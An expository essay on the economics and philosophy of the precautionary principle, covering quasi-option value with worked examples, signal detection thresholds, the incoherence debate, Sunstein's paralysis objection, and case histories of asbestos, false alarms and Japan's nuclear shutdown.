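The principle of non-regression would forbid lawmakers to lower any level of protection already achieved. Its legal status is uncertain, according to the European Law Blog. The Court of Justice has derived such a principle from the EU's founding values, but in a case about the appointment of judges. The legal scholars Hasler and González base an environmental version on the precautionary principle and use it to argue against the pesticide parts of Omnibus X. They would test whether a relaxation is proportionate, giving extra weight to precaution.

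Whether non-regression allows loosening a rule on good evidence depends on what "level of protection" means. If it means the strictness of the rule, no regulator could lift a ban prompted by a false alarm. That would contradict the duty of review in the precautionary principle, on which Hasler and González rely.

It makes more sense to define protection by the risk people bear. Suppose a society accepts up to ten illnesses per million people from a product. Early studies put the risk anywhere between zero and 100 per million, so the regulator bans the product. Better studies then narrow the range to between zero and five. Lifting the ban makes the rule less strict, but the risk stays within the limit society chose. The reasoning was much the same when the BSE roadmap proposed to maintain consumer protection while changing the list of organs and the age limits.

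On this reading, non-regression would permit the 2021 feed changes, and also the new plant rules if category 1 plants are as safe as conventional ones. It is a stronger objection to ending pesticide renewals, because that would remove one of the main ways regulators obtain risk assessments, whereas the feed changes were made after such assessments had reached a conclusion.

The European Law Blog objects that Hasler and González's test depends on disputed facts. For example, Hasler and González doubt that pesticide companies would invest their savings in safer products, but an economist could disagree. The objection is correct, but it applies to any principle that allows relaxation on good evidence, since somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good. A more useful rule would settle who has to produce the evidence. It could require a regulator that wants to loosen a restriction to publish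 the assessment it relies on and to keep monitoring long enough to discover a mistake.

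## When restricting first and learning later pays off

An early restriction is easier to justify if the regulator will loosen it once better evidence arrives. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to calculate how much easier by treating precaution as two decisions, one now and one after scientists have learned more. Their results give the precautionary principle some support, though less than its defenders often assume. Restricting first is worthwhile when the possible harm is hard to undo, not just large, and the coming evidence is good enough to change the decision.

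### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic example in 1974. Somebody wants to build on a stretch of wilderness, but nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. Nobody can restore the land if builders clear it and it turns out to have been precious, whereas if the authorities wait and it turns out to matter little, the builders can still go ahead and the only loss is the delay. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, explains that this combination of irreversibility, learning and a second chance to decide makes building now less worthwhile.

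Economists call the effect quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when better information is coming. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion as Arrow and Fisher in the same year. According to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), the effect holds even for a risk-neutral society, which cares only about the average outcome, so the argument does not depend on people disliking risk.

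The quasi-option value of restricting first is zero if no research is under way, or if officials would keep the restriction whatever the results. The EU directive on the five beef hormones specifies no finding that would end the ban, so the ban is hard to defend on this ground.

### A worked example

Suppose that a technology yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a one-in-ten chance that it is harmful, in which case deploying it at all causes irreversible damage of 150. The regulator is risk-neutral. Deploying now is worth

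20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5.

If a regulator waits one period and learns nothing, the danger stays the same but the benefit is halved. Deploying would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the regulator would never deploy, which makes waiting worth 0. On these figures, deploying now looks right.

Suppose a perfect test will be ready after one period. With probability 0.9 it shows the technology is safe, and the regulator allows it for the remaining period. Otherwise the technology stays off the market. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 5 from deploying now. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the test and waiting without it. It is also 9, because waiting without the test is worth 0.

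Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that this one wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe technologies and detects 80 per cent of harmful ones. A safe technology gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and yields 10. A harmful one gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and causes a net loss of 140. Waiting is worth

0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 140 = 5.3,

which is only just better than deploying now. If the test detects 70 per cent of harmful technologies, harmful ones get through with probability 0.03, and the value of waiting falls to 8.1 − 4.2 = 3.9. The regulator should then deploy at once.

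The break-even point comes from comparing what waiting costs with what it saves. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10. False alarms cost another 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, for a total of 10.9. In return, the regulator avoids a net loss of 140 whenever the technology is harmful and the test detects it. If *d* is the detection rate, that saving is 0.1 × 140 × *d* = 14*d*. Waiting pays when

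14*d* > 10.9, or *d* > 0.78 approximately.

So a restriction is justified here if the test detects 80 per cent of dangers but not if it detects 70 per cent, even though the danger is the same. This is a problem for AI, where people disagree about how reliable the tests are.

False alarms matter less in this example than missed dangers. If the test detected every harmful technology, waiting would be worthwhile even if it wrongly failed up to 44 per cent of safe ones. With the 80 per cent test, waiting for the result is still the best available policy, even though slightly more than half of the technologies the regulator stops for failing are safe.

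The decision also depends on the initial probability of harm, *p*. Deploying now is worth 20 − 150*p*, and waiting for a perfect test is worth 10(1 − *p*), so waiting is better when *p* exceeds about 7 per cent. Above about 13 per cent, deploying has a negative value and the regulator should restrict the technology even if no test is coming. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, which ignores the prospect of learning, therefore gives the wrong answer only when *p* is between about 7 and 13 per cent.

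The case for waiting is much weaker if the harm is reversible. Suppose that the damage is 75 in each period of use instead of 150 at the start, that it becomes visible within the first period, and that it stops when the regulator withdraws the technology. Deploying now is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 in the first period. In the second period the regulator continues only if the technology has proved safe, which adds 9. The total of 11.5 exceeds the 9 from waiting for a perfect test, so a monitored release is better than a ban for dangers like this.

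### When the prospect of learning calls for less caution

The example has a single yes-or-no decision, but many dangers build up with use. Asbestos fibres accumulate in the lungs and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, so society has to decide how much use to allow as well as whether to allow any. Gollier and colleagues study this case and find that expecting better information can justify allowing more use today.

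Economists have compared two hypothetical societies that face the same danger from a substance and start with the same beliefs about it. Research will reveal something about the danger before the second period in only one of them. If the society that expects the research should consume less of the substance in the first period than the other, economic theory supports early caution.

In the model, society consumes an amount *c*₁ in the first period, sees the research results and then chooses *c*₂. A fraction *δ* of the first amount is still toxic in the second period. The damage is the remaining stock, *δc*₁ + *c*₂, multiplied by an unknown severity *x*. Society chooses *c*₁ to maximise

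*u*(*c*₁) + E[ max E *v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂)) ],

where *u* and *v* measure satisfaction in the two periods, the outer E averages over the possible research results, and the maximum is over *c*₂.

Better research has two opposite effects on current consumption, *c*₁. It lets society adjust its later consumption to the true danger, which makes society better off on average in the second period. People therefore worry less about the future and consume more now, which Gollier and colleagues call the wealth effect. But society will also respond more strongly to good and bad news, so its future is more variable as seen before the news arrives. People who prepare for this variability consume less now, which is the precautionary effect.

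The strength of the wealth effect depends on absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, which measures dislike of risk. The strength of the precautionary effect depends on absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. If the risk is small, or if there are only two possible levels of severity, better research justifies less consumption today exactly when

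*P* > 2*A*.

Economists most often use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion *γ*, for which prudence at consumption level *s* is (*γ* + 1)/*s* and risk aversion is *γ*/*s*. The condition that prudence exceed twice risk aversion then becomes *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or *γ* < 1. At *γ* = 1 the prospect of learning makes no difference, and when *γ* is above 1 it justifies consuming more.

A person with *γ* = 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their consumption for life, and a person with *γ* below 1 would take it. Most people would probably refuse, which suggests that the condition for early caution often fails. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the historically high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. They also prove that for any utility function outside one convenient mathematical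 family, better research justifies less caution in some situations and more in others.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. In a second version of the model, society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. Consuming less now therefore has a quasi-option value, because it leaves more room to react to bad news. Gollier and colleagues simulated both versions for three values of *γ*, gradually making the research more informative.

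| *γ* | First-period consumption if the stock is removable | First-period consumption if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to below 2 |
| 1 | Does not change | Falls once the research is informative enough |
| 2 | Rises | Falls over part of the range and rises over another |

The middle row may explain why, in several well-known climate-economics models, the prospect of learning hardly affected how much to cut emissions now. People used this result to argue for modest cuts. Many of these models assumed *γ* = 1, and Gollier and colleagues suspect that this assumption, together with the absence of any irreversibility constraint, produced the result.

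Gollier and Treich conclude in a later book chapter that the case for more flexibility under more uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" once the wealth and precautionary effects are counted. This is fair for dangers as large as climate change, where the outcome affects how rich or poor everyone will be. It matters less for a pesticide or a packaging coating, because the stakes are small relative to a country's total consumption. Society can then be close to risk-neutral, so both effects nearly vanish and quasi-option value remains. In either case, irreversible harm gives a regulator a stronger argument than uncertainty alone.

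### Where to set the threshold

These models are about evidence that has yet to arrive. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for telling a signal from noise, to ask what a regulator should do with the evidence already available. A test gives each technology a score, and harmful technologies score higher on average. The regulator restricts everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful technologies but also restricts more harmless ones.

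At the best threshold, the score is exactly *L* times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a safe one, where

*L* = (probability of safety × extra cost of a false alarm) ÷ (probability of harm × extra cost of a missed danger).

In the worked example, banning a safe technology for both periods forfeits 20, and allowing a harmful one costs a net 130. Multiplied by their probabilities, these costs are 18 and 13, so *L* is about 1.4. (The difference between 18 and 13 is 5, the value of deploying now.)

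How often the regulator should restrict also depends on discriminability (*d*′), the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe technologies divided by the spread of the scores. The table applies Kaivanto's formula to the worked example and to a version with ten times the damage.

| Damage if harmful | Weak test (*d*′ = 0.2) | Strong test (*d*′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Restrict 4% of safe and 6% of harmful technologies | Restrict 12% of safe and 80% of harmful ones |
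| 1,500 | Restrict practically everything | Restrict 52% of safe and 98% of harmful ones |

With the weak test, the result hardly matters. The regulator should allow nearly everything when the damage is 150, which Kaivanto calls a green-light decision, and ban everything when it is 1,500, a red-light decision. Amber decisions are the cases in between, where the result does matter. The weak precautionary principle corresponds to the red light, because the regulator restricts at once without waiting for a decisive experiment. But the same reasoning leads to an immediate green light when false alarms are the worse error. Kaivanto identifies this with a weak version of the "innovation principle", which industry groups in the EU have promoted since 2013 and under which officials should assess how their rules affect innovation. On this account the two principles do not conflict, since both require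 regulators to account fully for both kinds of error.

The model may also explain why debates polarise when people stop trusting scientists. People who think the tests reveal nothing treat *d*′ as zero. Any difference between the two expected costs then justifies either a total ban or no restriction at all, so groups that estimate the costs differently can reach opposite conclusions.

Many scientific fields instead set the threshold to allow a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, regardless of how much harm errors would do. With the strong test and damage of 150, a regulator following that convention would catch only 64 per cent of harmful technologies, compared with 80 per cent at the best threshold. A regulator who waits for a statistically significant result is therefore using a standard that was not designed for the decision. Kaivanto regards this gap between scientific convention and the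 requirements of policy as a problem, and it is a better argument for precaution than a general appeal to safety.

Kaivanto rejects the general question of when precaution is justified, because the costs depend on the measure. A regulator has to evaluate a warning label, a ban for children and a total ban separately, counting any new danger each one creates. Among the measures that pass the red-light test, the regulator should choose the one with the highest net benefit, if that benefit is positive.

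A regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial of limited length and scale, keeps the possible damage small enough for an amber light while everyone learns. Kaivanto thinks this suits particular uses of AI but not foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks, because nobody can credibly estimate the loss from each error for a system with so many uses. This objection is sound, but it also applies to Kaivanto's own method. Without those estimates, nobody can calculate *L* for a foundation model, so nobody can use the method to determine whether a red, amber or green light is right.

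### Whether the principle is incoherent

Kaivanto's calculation measures every outcome on one scale of losses. Some defenders of strong precaution reject this because they think no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) uses two theorems to argue that a decision rule based on this idea contradicts other requirements of rational choice.

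The first theorem concerns a simple rule under which a decision-maker prefers the act less likely to have a fatal outcome, and treats two acts as equally good if a fatal outcome is equally likely. Peterson contrasts this rule with a condition called covariance, under which an act is better the less likely a bad outcome is, other things being equal. For example, two treatments might each kill one patient in a thousand, but the first cures most of the others while the second leaves most of them ill. Under the simple rule the treatments are equally good, but under covariance the first is better.

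Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that these two requirements conflict even without Peterson's further assumptions. But as Stewart acknowledges, a defender of precaution can easily avoid the conflict by dropping the second half of the rule and letting the cure rate decide between equally deadly treatments.

Peterson's second theorem closes that exit. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions that cannot all hold:

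- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies when the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Archimedes.** If a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely relative to a worse non-fatal one, some non-negligible reduction in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
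- **Total order.** The decision-maker can rank the available acts, and the rankings are consistent. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Dominance.** Nobody prefers an act to an alternative that turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Peterson considers the last three reasonable and so rejects the first. The principle could still guide what people believe or how they organise decisions, but not which act they choose.

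Boyer-Kassem accepts the argument's logic but disputes its conditions, partly because they require a complete list of possible outcomes. Precaution matters most when no such list exists, as when chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, turned out to damage the ozone layer.

Another objection is that Peterson's precaution condition takes into account only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leak at a nuclear plant that a crew can repair in two ways. The first method kills the crew in one situation, which has a probability of 10 per cent. The second kills them in eight situations with a probability of 4 per cent each, or 32 per cent in all. Under Peterson's condition, the crew should use the second method because 4 per cent is lower than 10 per cent, but no cautious person would choose it. This is a convincing objection to Peterson's wording, though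 a defender of the theorem could try to repair the condition by adding up the probabilities of the fatal outcomes.

The objection to the Archimedean condition is more fundamental. The condition assumes that people can trade a risk of death against ordinary gains at some rate. Anyone who believes that catastrophes are categorically worse than other losses already rejects such trades, so the theorem shows only that they disagree with Peterson, not that they contradict themselves.

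The dispute continued with Peterson's reply, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem's response, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart later strengthened Peterson's side by showing that the contradictions survive in weaker forms of the conditions, even if some outcomes cannot be compared in value and some events cannot be compared in likelihood. A defender of precaution who argues that lives and money are incommensurable therefore also has to say which of the weaker conditions to give up.

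The theorems do little to undermine precaution as governments practise it. Peterson holds that every sensible version of the principle implies the precaution condition, but the Rio Declaration and the Commission's guidelines of 2000 both take costs into account. Under either text, a government may accept a somewhat higher risk of a fatal outcome in return for a large enough benefit. The theorems count against strong versions that give safety absolute priority. Those versions also have a practical problem, because nearly every useful activity carries some risk of death.

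### When nobody knows the probabilities

The worked example assumes a one-in-ten chance of harm, but precaution is meant for cases where no such figure exists. Suppose experts can say only that the probability is between 5 and 15 per cent. At 5 per cent, deploying now is worth 12.5 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 9.5. At 15 per cent, deploying is worth −2.5 and waiting is worth 8.5, so the better option depends on where in the range the true probability lies. A regulator who compares the worst case for each option would wait, since 8.5 is better than −2.5, but comparing worst cases is a choice about how to treat uncertainty and does not follow from the evidence.

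People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but most would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite.

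Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, build a theory of precaution on this distinction. One of them is the Claude Henry who helped to discover quasi-option value. They think that the later models missed the point by concentrating on how uncertainty resolves over time. The treaties are about a lack of conclusive science, and a decision-maker can face that even when nothing new is coming. (A version of Henry and Henry's paper appeared in the *Annals of Economics and Statistics* in 2026.)

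They represent scientific knowledge as a set of theories, each with its own probabilities for events. An event is unambiguous if all the theories give it the same probability, and an act is unambiguous if its results depend only on such events. A non-precautionary planner chooses the best unambiguous act and ignores the rest, like an official who refuses to spend money until the science is conclusive. Their main theorem is that such a planner does worse than one who considers every act.

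One example is a country that generates all its electricity from coal. It can switch to gas, which emits less carbon dioxide, and it can also pay for research into a carbon-free technology. Suppose scientists agree on the probability of serious climate damage but not on the prospects of the research. Their estimates of the probability that the damage is serious and the research succeeds range from 10 to 30 per cent. The non-precautionary planner considers gas and ignores the research. But if gas would still cause damage of 100, the research is worth at least 10 even on the lowest estimate, so ignoring it is a mistake if it costs less than 10.

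Henry and Henry point out that precaution can mean trying something new, contrary to the common belief that it always favours conservative choices. They admit that their theorem follows trivially from the fact that a planner with fewer options cannot do better. The theorem shows that lack of certainty is a bad reason to leave an option out, which is close to what the Rio Declaration says. Which uncertain option to choose still depends on how much weight society gives to the worst theory. The theorem also requires a list of possible events, so it does not help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

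### When the restriction is hard to undo

In the worked example, a restriction is a pause that ends when the test result arrives. The EU's "provisional" hormone ban shows that such a pause can last more than two decades. A company may also abandon a product during the wait.

Suppose that a one-period restriction becomes permanent with probability *q*, whatever the test shows. Waiting for a perfect test is then worth 9(1 − *q*), which is better than deploying now if *q* is below 44 per cent. Waiting for the test that detects 80 per cent of dangers is worth 5.3(1 − *q*), which is better than deploying now only if *q* is below about 6 per cent. Unless the test is very good, the regulator therefore can't justify a restriction without a reliable way of ending it.

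The investments a rule requires can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad's observation that a country that builds pollution controls and then learns the damage is small cannot immediately get its money back. In Kolstad's model, where later controls must be at least as strict as earlier ones, this irreversibility makes early precaution the wrong policy. Quasi-option value then favours waiting before restricting. Kaivanto counts the value of future information only in the cost of a missed danger, but if a restriction is hard to undo, that value also belongs in the cost of a false alarm.

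All these calculations also assume that the evidence arrives whether or not the regulator restricts the technology. That assumption is reasonable for laboratory tests of a packaging coating, but it fails when the evidence comes from use or from the restricted research, as with the pause on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. If a restriction stops all learning, waiting in the worked example is worth 0 and the regulator should allow deployment at once. An exemption for controlled research can restore most of the value of waiting, if the research does not risk causing the irreversible harm.

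## Missed dangers, false alarms and the cost of restrictions

A regulator deciding whether to impose a restriction has to compare the harm from a missed danger with the harm from a false alarm. Real figures for either are hard to find, partly because a restriction can create dangers of its own. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that, because of these new dangers, a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Some missed dangers have done great harm, but the best-known count of false alarms can't establish how common false alarms are.

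### The paralysis objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle and finds the Commission's 2000 guidelines largely sensible. He objects to a strong version that requires regulators to act against any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

Suppose a government applies that rule to nuclear power. A reactor might melt down, so the government must ban reactors. But a country without reactors will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the same rule tells the government not to ban them. Doing nothing is no way out, because it leaves the first risk in place. Sunstein calls the principle paralysing because it rules out every option. (He needs none of the axioms in Peterson's theorems on formal incoherence, only the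 fact that most choices carry some risk.)

Restrictions can do harm by delaying benefits. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs, but other patients may die waiting for drugs that work. Restrictions can also create new dangers, known as countervailing risks. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. This would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives, or roughly $1.8 million to $40 million per life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that treatment costs had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water.

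Sunstein thinks the principle is popular because certain mental habits hide most of these risks. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so a drug's side effects count for more than the cures patients miss. They assume that nature is benign. They worry about plane crashes, which come easily to mind, and forget heatwaves. They react to how terrible an outcome would be without asking how likely it is, and they overlook a rule's effects outside the problem it was meant to solve. This is plausible, but the same habits also lead people to miss dangers. People who worry little about familiar hazards will tolerate a harmful product for a long time if they grew up with it.

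### How defenders answer

EU pesticide law suggests that a strong version of the precautionary principle need not be "paralysing". The law applies such a version and still gives a clear instruction, because the burden of proof lies with the seller and not with the official who refuses approval. Sunstein would reply that this rule works only because it ignores what farmers will spray instead. That complaint is fair, but it means that a strong version can give a clear answer that is wrong, not that it fails to give one.

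Defenders also say that a danger has to be scientifically plausible before the principle applies. Without that threshold, anyone could find a reason to ban anything. Any food might have an undiscovered long-term effect, for example, and so might whatever people ate in its place. But the version of the principle that Sunstein attacks already includes a plausibility threshold. It rules out imaginary dangers but doesn't resolve conflicts between real ones, such as meltdowns and coal smoke.

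In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to resolve those conflicts with two tests of proportionality. A measure is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it would not also forbid it, and it is efficient if no other consistent measure would work at lower cost. A ban on reactors that leads to more coal use fails the consistency test if the harm from coal is serious and plausible enough for the same version of the principle to apply. The government would then need another measure, such as stricter design standards for reactors.

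Such a measure often exists. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how American officials dealt with nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. A ban would have replaced one danger with the other. Instead, in 1978 the Department of Agriculture ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the compounds. Officials were lucky that chemists had a blocking agent. Where none is available, Steel's tests may still leave a choice between two serious dangers.

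Other philosophers would limit the principle to the worst cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner would have decision-makers choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under conditions adapted from John Rawls. They must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept. The feared outcomes must also be realistic. Sunstein moved in this direction in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where regulators cannot assign probabilities to the worst outcomes. He later developed a version for irreversible harm that draws on the value of keeping options open.

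This is the best of the replies. It gives clear guidance when only one option could end in catastrophe, but it does not help a government that considers both a nuclear meltdown and climate change catastrophic. It would also exclude much of EU food law, since hormone residues in beef, whatever their risk, are not a catastrophe in Gardiner's sense. Someone who wants to apply precaution to ordinary products has to rely on proportionality, and therefore on estimates of what restrictions cost and prevent.

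### A century of warnings about asbestos

The best-known evidence on missed dangers comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body that reports on the state of the environment. Its first volume of case histories, published in 2001, covers 1896 to 2000. The volume contains 14 expert studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, and many are about officials who ignored clear warnings. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, followed in 2013. Even Sunstein cites the first volume, in a footnote, as evidence that governments responded too slowly to real risks.

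Asbestos is the classic case:

- In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers.
- In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory.
- In 1931 Britain introduced dust controls, after a government study found scarred lungs in many long-serving workers.
- In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that asbestos workers had a high rate of lung cancer.
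- In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in miners and in people who had merely lived near the mines.
- In 1999 the EU banned nearly all remaining uses, and gave member states until 2005 to comply.

Dust control, rather than a ban, would have been a proportionate response to what Deane reported in 1898. She had seen sick workers but knew nothing about cancer, and asbestos prevented fires. Britain introduced dust control 33 years after her warning and banned asbestos after 101 years. Each new finding in between justified a tighter rule. Most of the harm probably came from failing to tighten the rules as the evidence grew, rather than from failing to ban asbestos at the first suspicion.

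In the United States, fear that substitutes for asbestos might also be dangerous contributed to the delay. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly considered that danger. Sunstein uses the case to show how precaution can defeat its own purpose, since some of the substitutes can also cause cancer. That risk was a good reason to compare the materials, but the comparison did not require the 33 years that passed before the EPA banned white asbestos, the last type in commercial use in the country, in 2024.

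The agency's case histories show how much damage a missed danger can do, but not how often early warnings turn out to be right, because the editors picked warnings that did. Hansen and Tickner report that all the cases in the first volume were missed dangers, and that the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

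Hansen and Tickner set out to fill that gap for the second volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation or a baseless scare. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies or, where none existed, reviews by national agencies and in scientific journals.

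A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken some mandatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", defined as at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
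| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk had to be weighed against another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false alarms was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. In January a new strain of influenza, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killing one. President Ford obtained $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them. The epidemic never came, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation.

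One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus began to spread, which would have kept the choice open. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly dismissed the idea during a coffee break because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason for concern, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks. A false alarm can result from a sound decision, and Hansen and Tickner consider the campaign defensible given what scientists knew.

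Only two of these cases, saccharin and food irradiation, involved restrictions. The swine flu campaign did not restrict anything, and neither did the 1971 campaign against a maize disease, in which the government had farmers plant extra maize to make up for losses that mostly did not occur. Saccharin had to carry a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, by a mechanism that most scientists now think does not operate in people. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization found food irradiation safe for consumers in 1981, and the FDA began approving new uses two years later.

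Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Louis Anthony Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, had already criticized an earlier version of the study in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomed the attempt to test the principle against history but objected that "questionable criteria" had led the researchers to label many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

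The false alarm rate depends heavily on how the undecided cases are classified. If we leave out the 11 alarms on which regulators never acted, 77 cases remain. Hansen and Tickner count four of them, or 5 per cent, as false alarms. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 77, or 47 per cent. That is unlikely, but the gap shows how much the standard of proof matters. Safety is so hard to prove that requiring high confidence in it will leave many harmless products undecided for decades.

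A rule can also be excessive when the danger is real. Hansen and Tickner classify all "pesticides" and all of America's abandoned hazardous waste sites as real risks, which they surely are. But critics of the programmes to control them usually object to how much money regulators spend on small risks, and showing that the risks exist doesn't answer that objection.

The figure of 4 out of 88 can't be used as an error rate for precaution either, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints, most of them from a handful of books and websites. A harmless chemical that nobody defended would not appear on it. The study does show that the critics' lists are poor evidence that precaution often goes wrong, since at least 28 of their supposed scares were about real dangers, including the thinning of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Hansen and Tickner suspect that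 some of the mislabelling was deliberate, and cite leaked documents about companies that recruited experts to deny risks.

They are too optimistic about how quickly regulators can catch over-regulation. Their own irradiation case took about 15 years to correct, and the EU was also slow to relax its BSE feed rules. The vaccine case is more encouraging for defenders of precaution. British parents had fewer children vaccinated after a study of 12 children raised the possibility of a link with autism, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine because large studies found no link. The threshold of plausibility kept the agencies from withdrawing their recommendation, although they could not prevent the alarm itself from doing harm.

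### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Hansen and Tickner do not count the American halt in reactor building as a false alarm. They argue that critics who call it one ignore radioactive waste and high construction costs. Japan's later experience is a more direct test of Sunstein's favourite example. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and replaced their output with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose.

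In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied how the higher prices affected people's health by comparing regions where prices rose by different amounts. As prices rose, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The economists estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of Japan's population.

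An earlier version, summarised in Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compares deaths from the shutdown with deaths from the accident. At that point, no deaths had been directly attributed to radiation, though projections put the eventual number at 130. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths. The earlier version concludes that within four years the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident, if the rest of the country reacted as the cities studied did.

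Closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths the shutdown caused should be compared with the deaths it could be expected to avert, rather than with those from Fukushima. Scaled up to the whole population, the 1,280 deaths become about 4,600, or some 1,150 a year. The accident and the evacuation together caused about 1,360. By this rough calculation, and counting only lives, the shutdown would have been worthwhile only if it prevented the equivalent of one Fukushima about every 14 months.

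That is hard to believe, even just after an accident. A defender of the shutdown could answer that the next accident might have been far worse, near a large city with the wind blowing toward it, and that averages are a poor guide to such an event. This is the kind of case Gardiner describes, except that the cautious option was also known to cause a steady number of deaths. The estimate leaves out air pollution and carbon dioxide from the extra fossil fuel, and including them would make the shutdown look worse.

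The case for the shutdown was strongest in the spring of 2011, when nobody knew whether other nuclear plants had the same weaknesses, and it weakened with every winter that passed. A pause of some months for inspections would have caused few deaths and might have revealed a great deal. The government could also have reduced the risk from cold directly by helping poor and elderly people pay their heating bills, which would have been better than restarting an unsafe reactor or letting people freeze.

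Most of the deaths on the other side of the comparison also came from a protective measure. Sunstein had raised the same doubt about the Soviet Union's relocation of 400,000 people after Chernobyl, because officials apparently never compared the harm from moving people with the harm from radiation. Evacuation in the first hours may be unavoidable, but keeping people away for years is a separate decision that officials can review.

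### Whether regulators are consistent

If every option carries some risk, a government must choose which risks to be cautious about. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines call for consistency between similar measures. In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) checked 15 EU laws, decisions and judgments against those guidelines. They selected the cases for variety and relevance, rather than at random, from more than 200 documents that mention the principle. They graded each case from weak to strong according to the severity of the possible harm, the evidence required and the kind of action taken.

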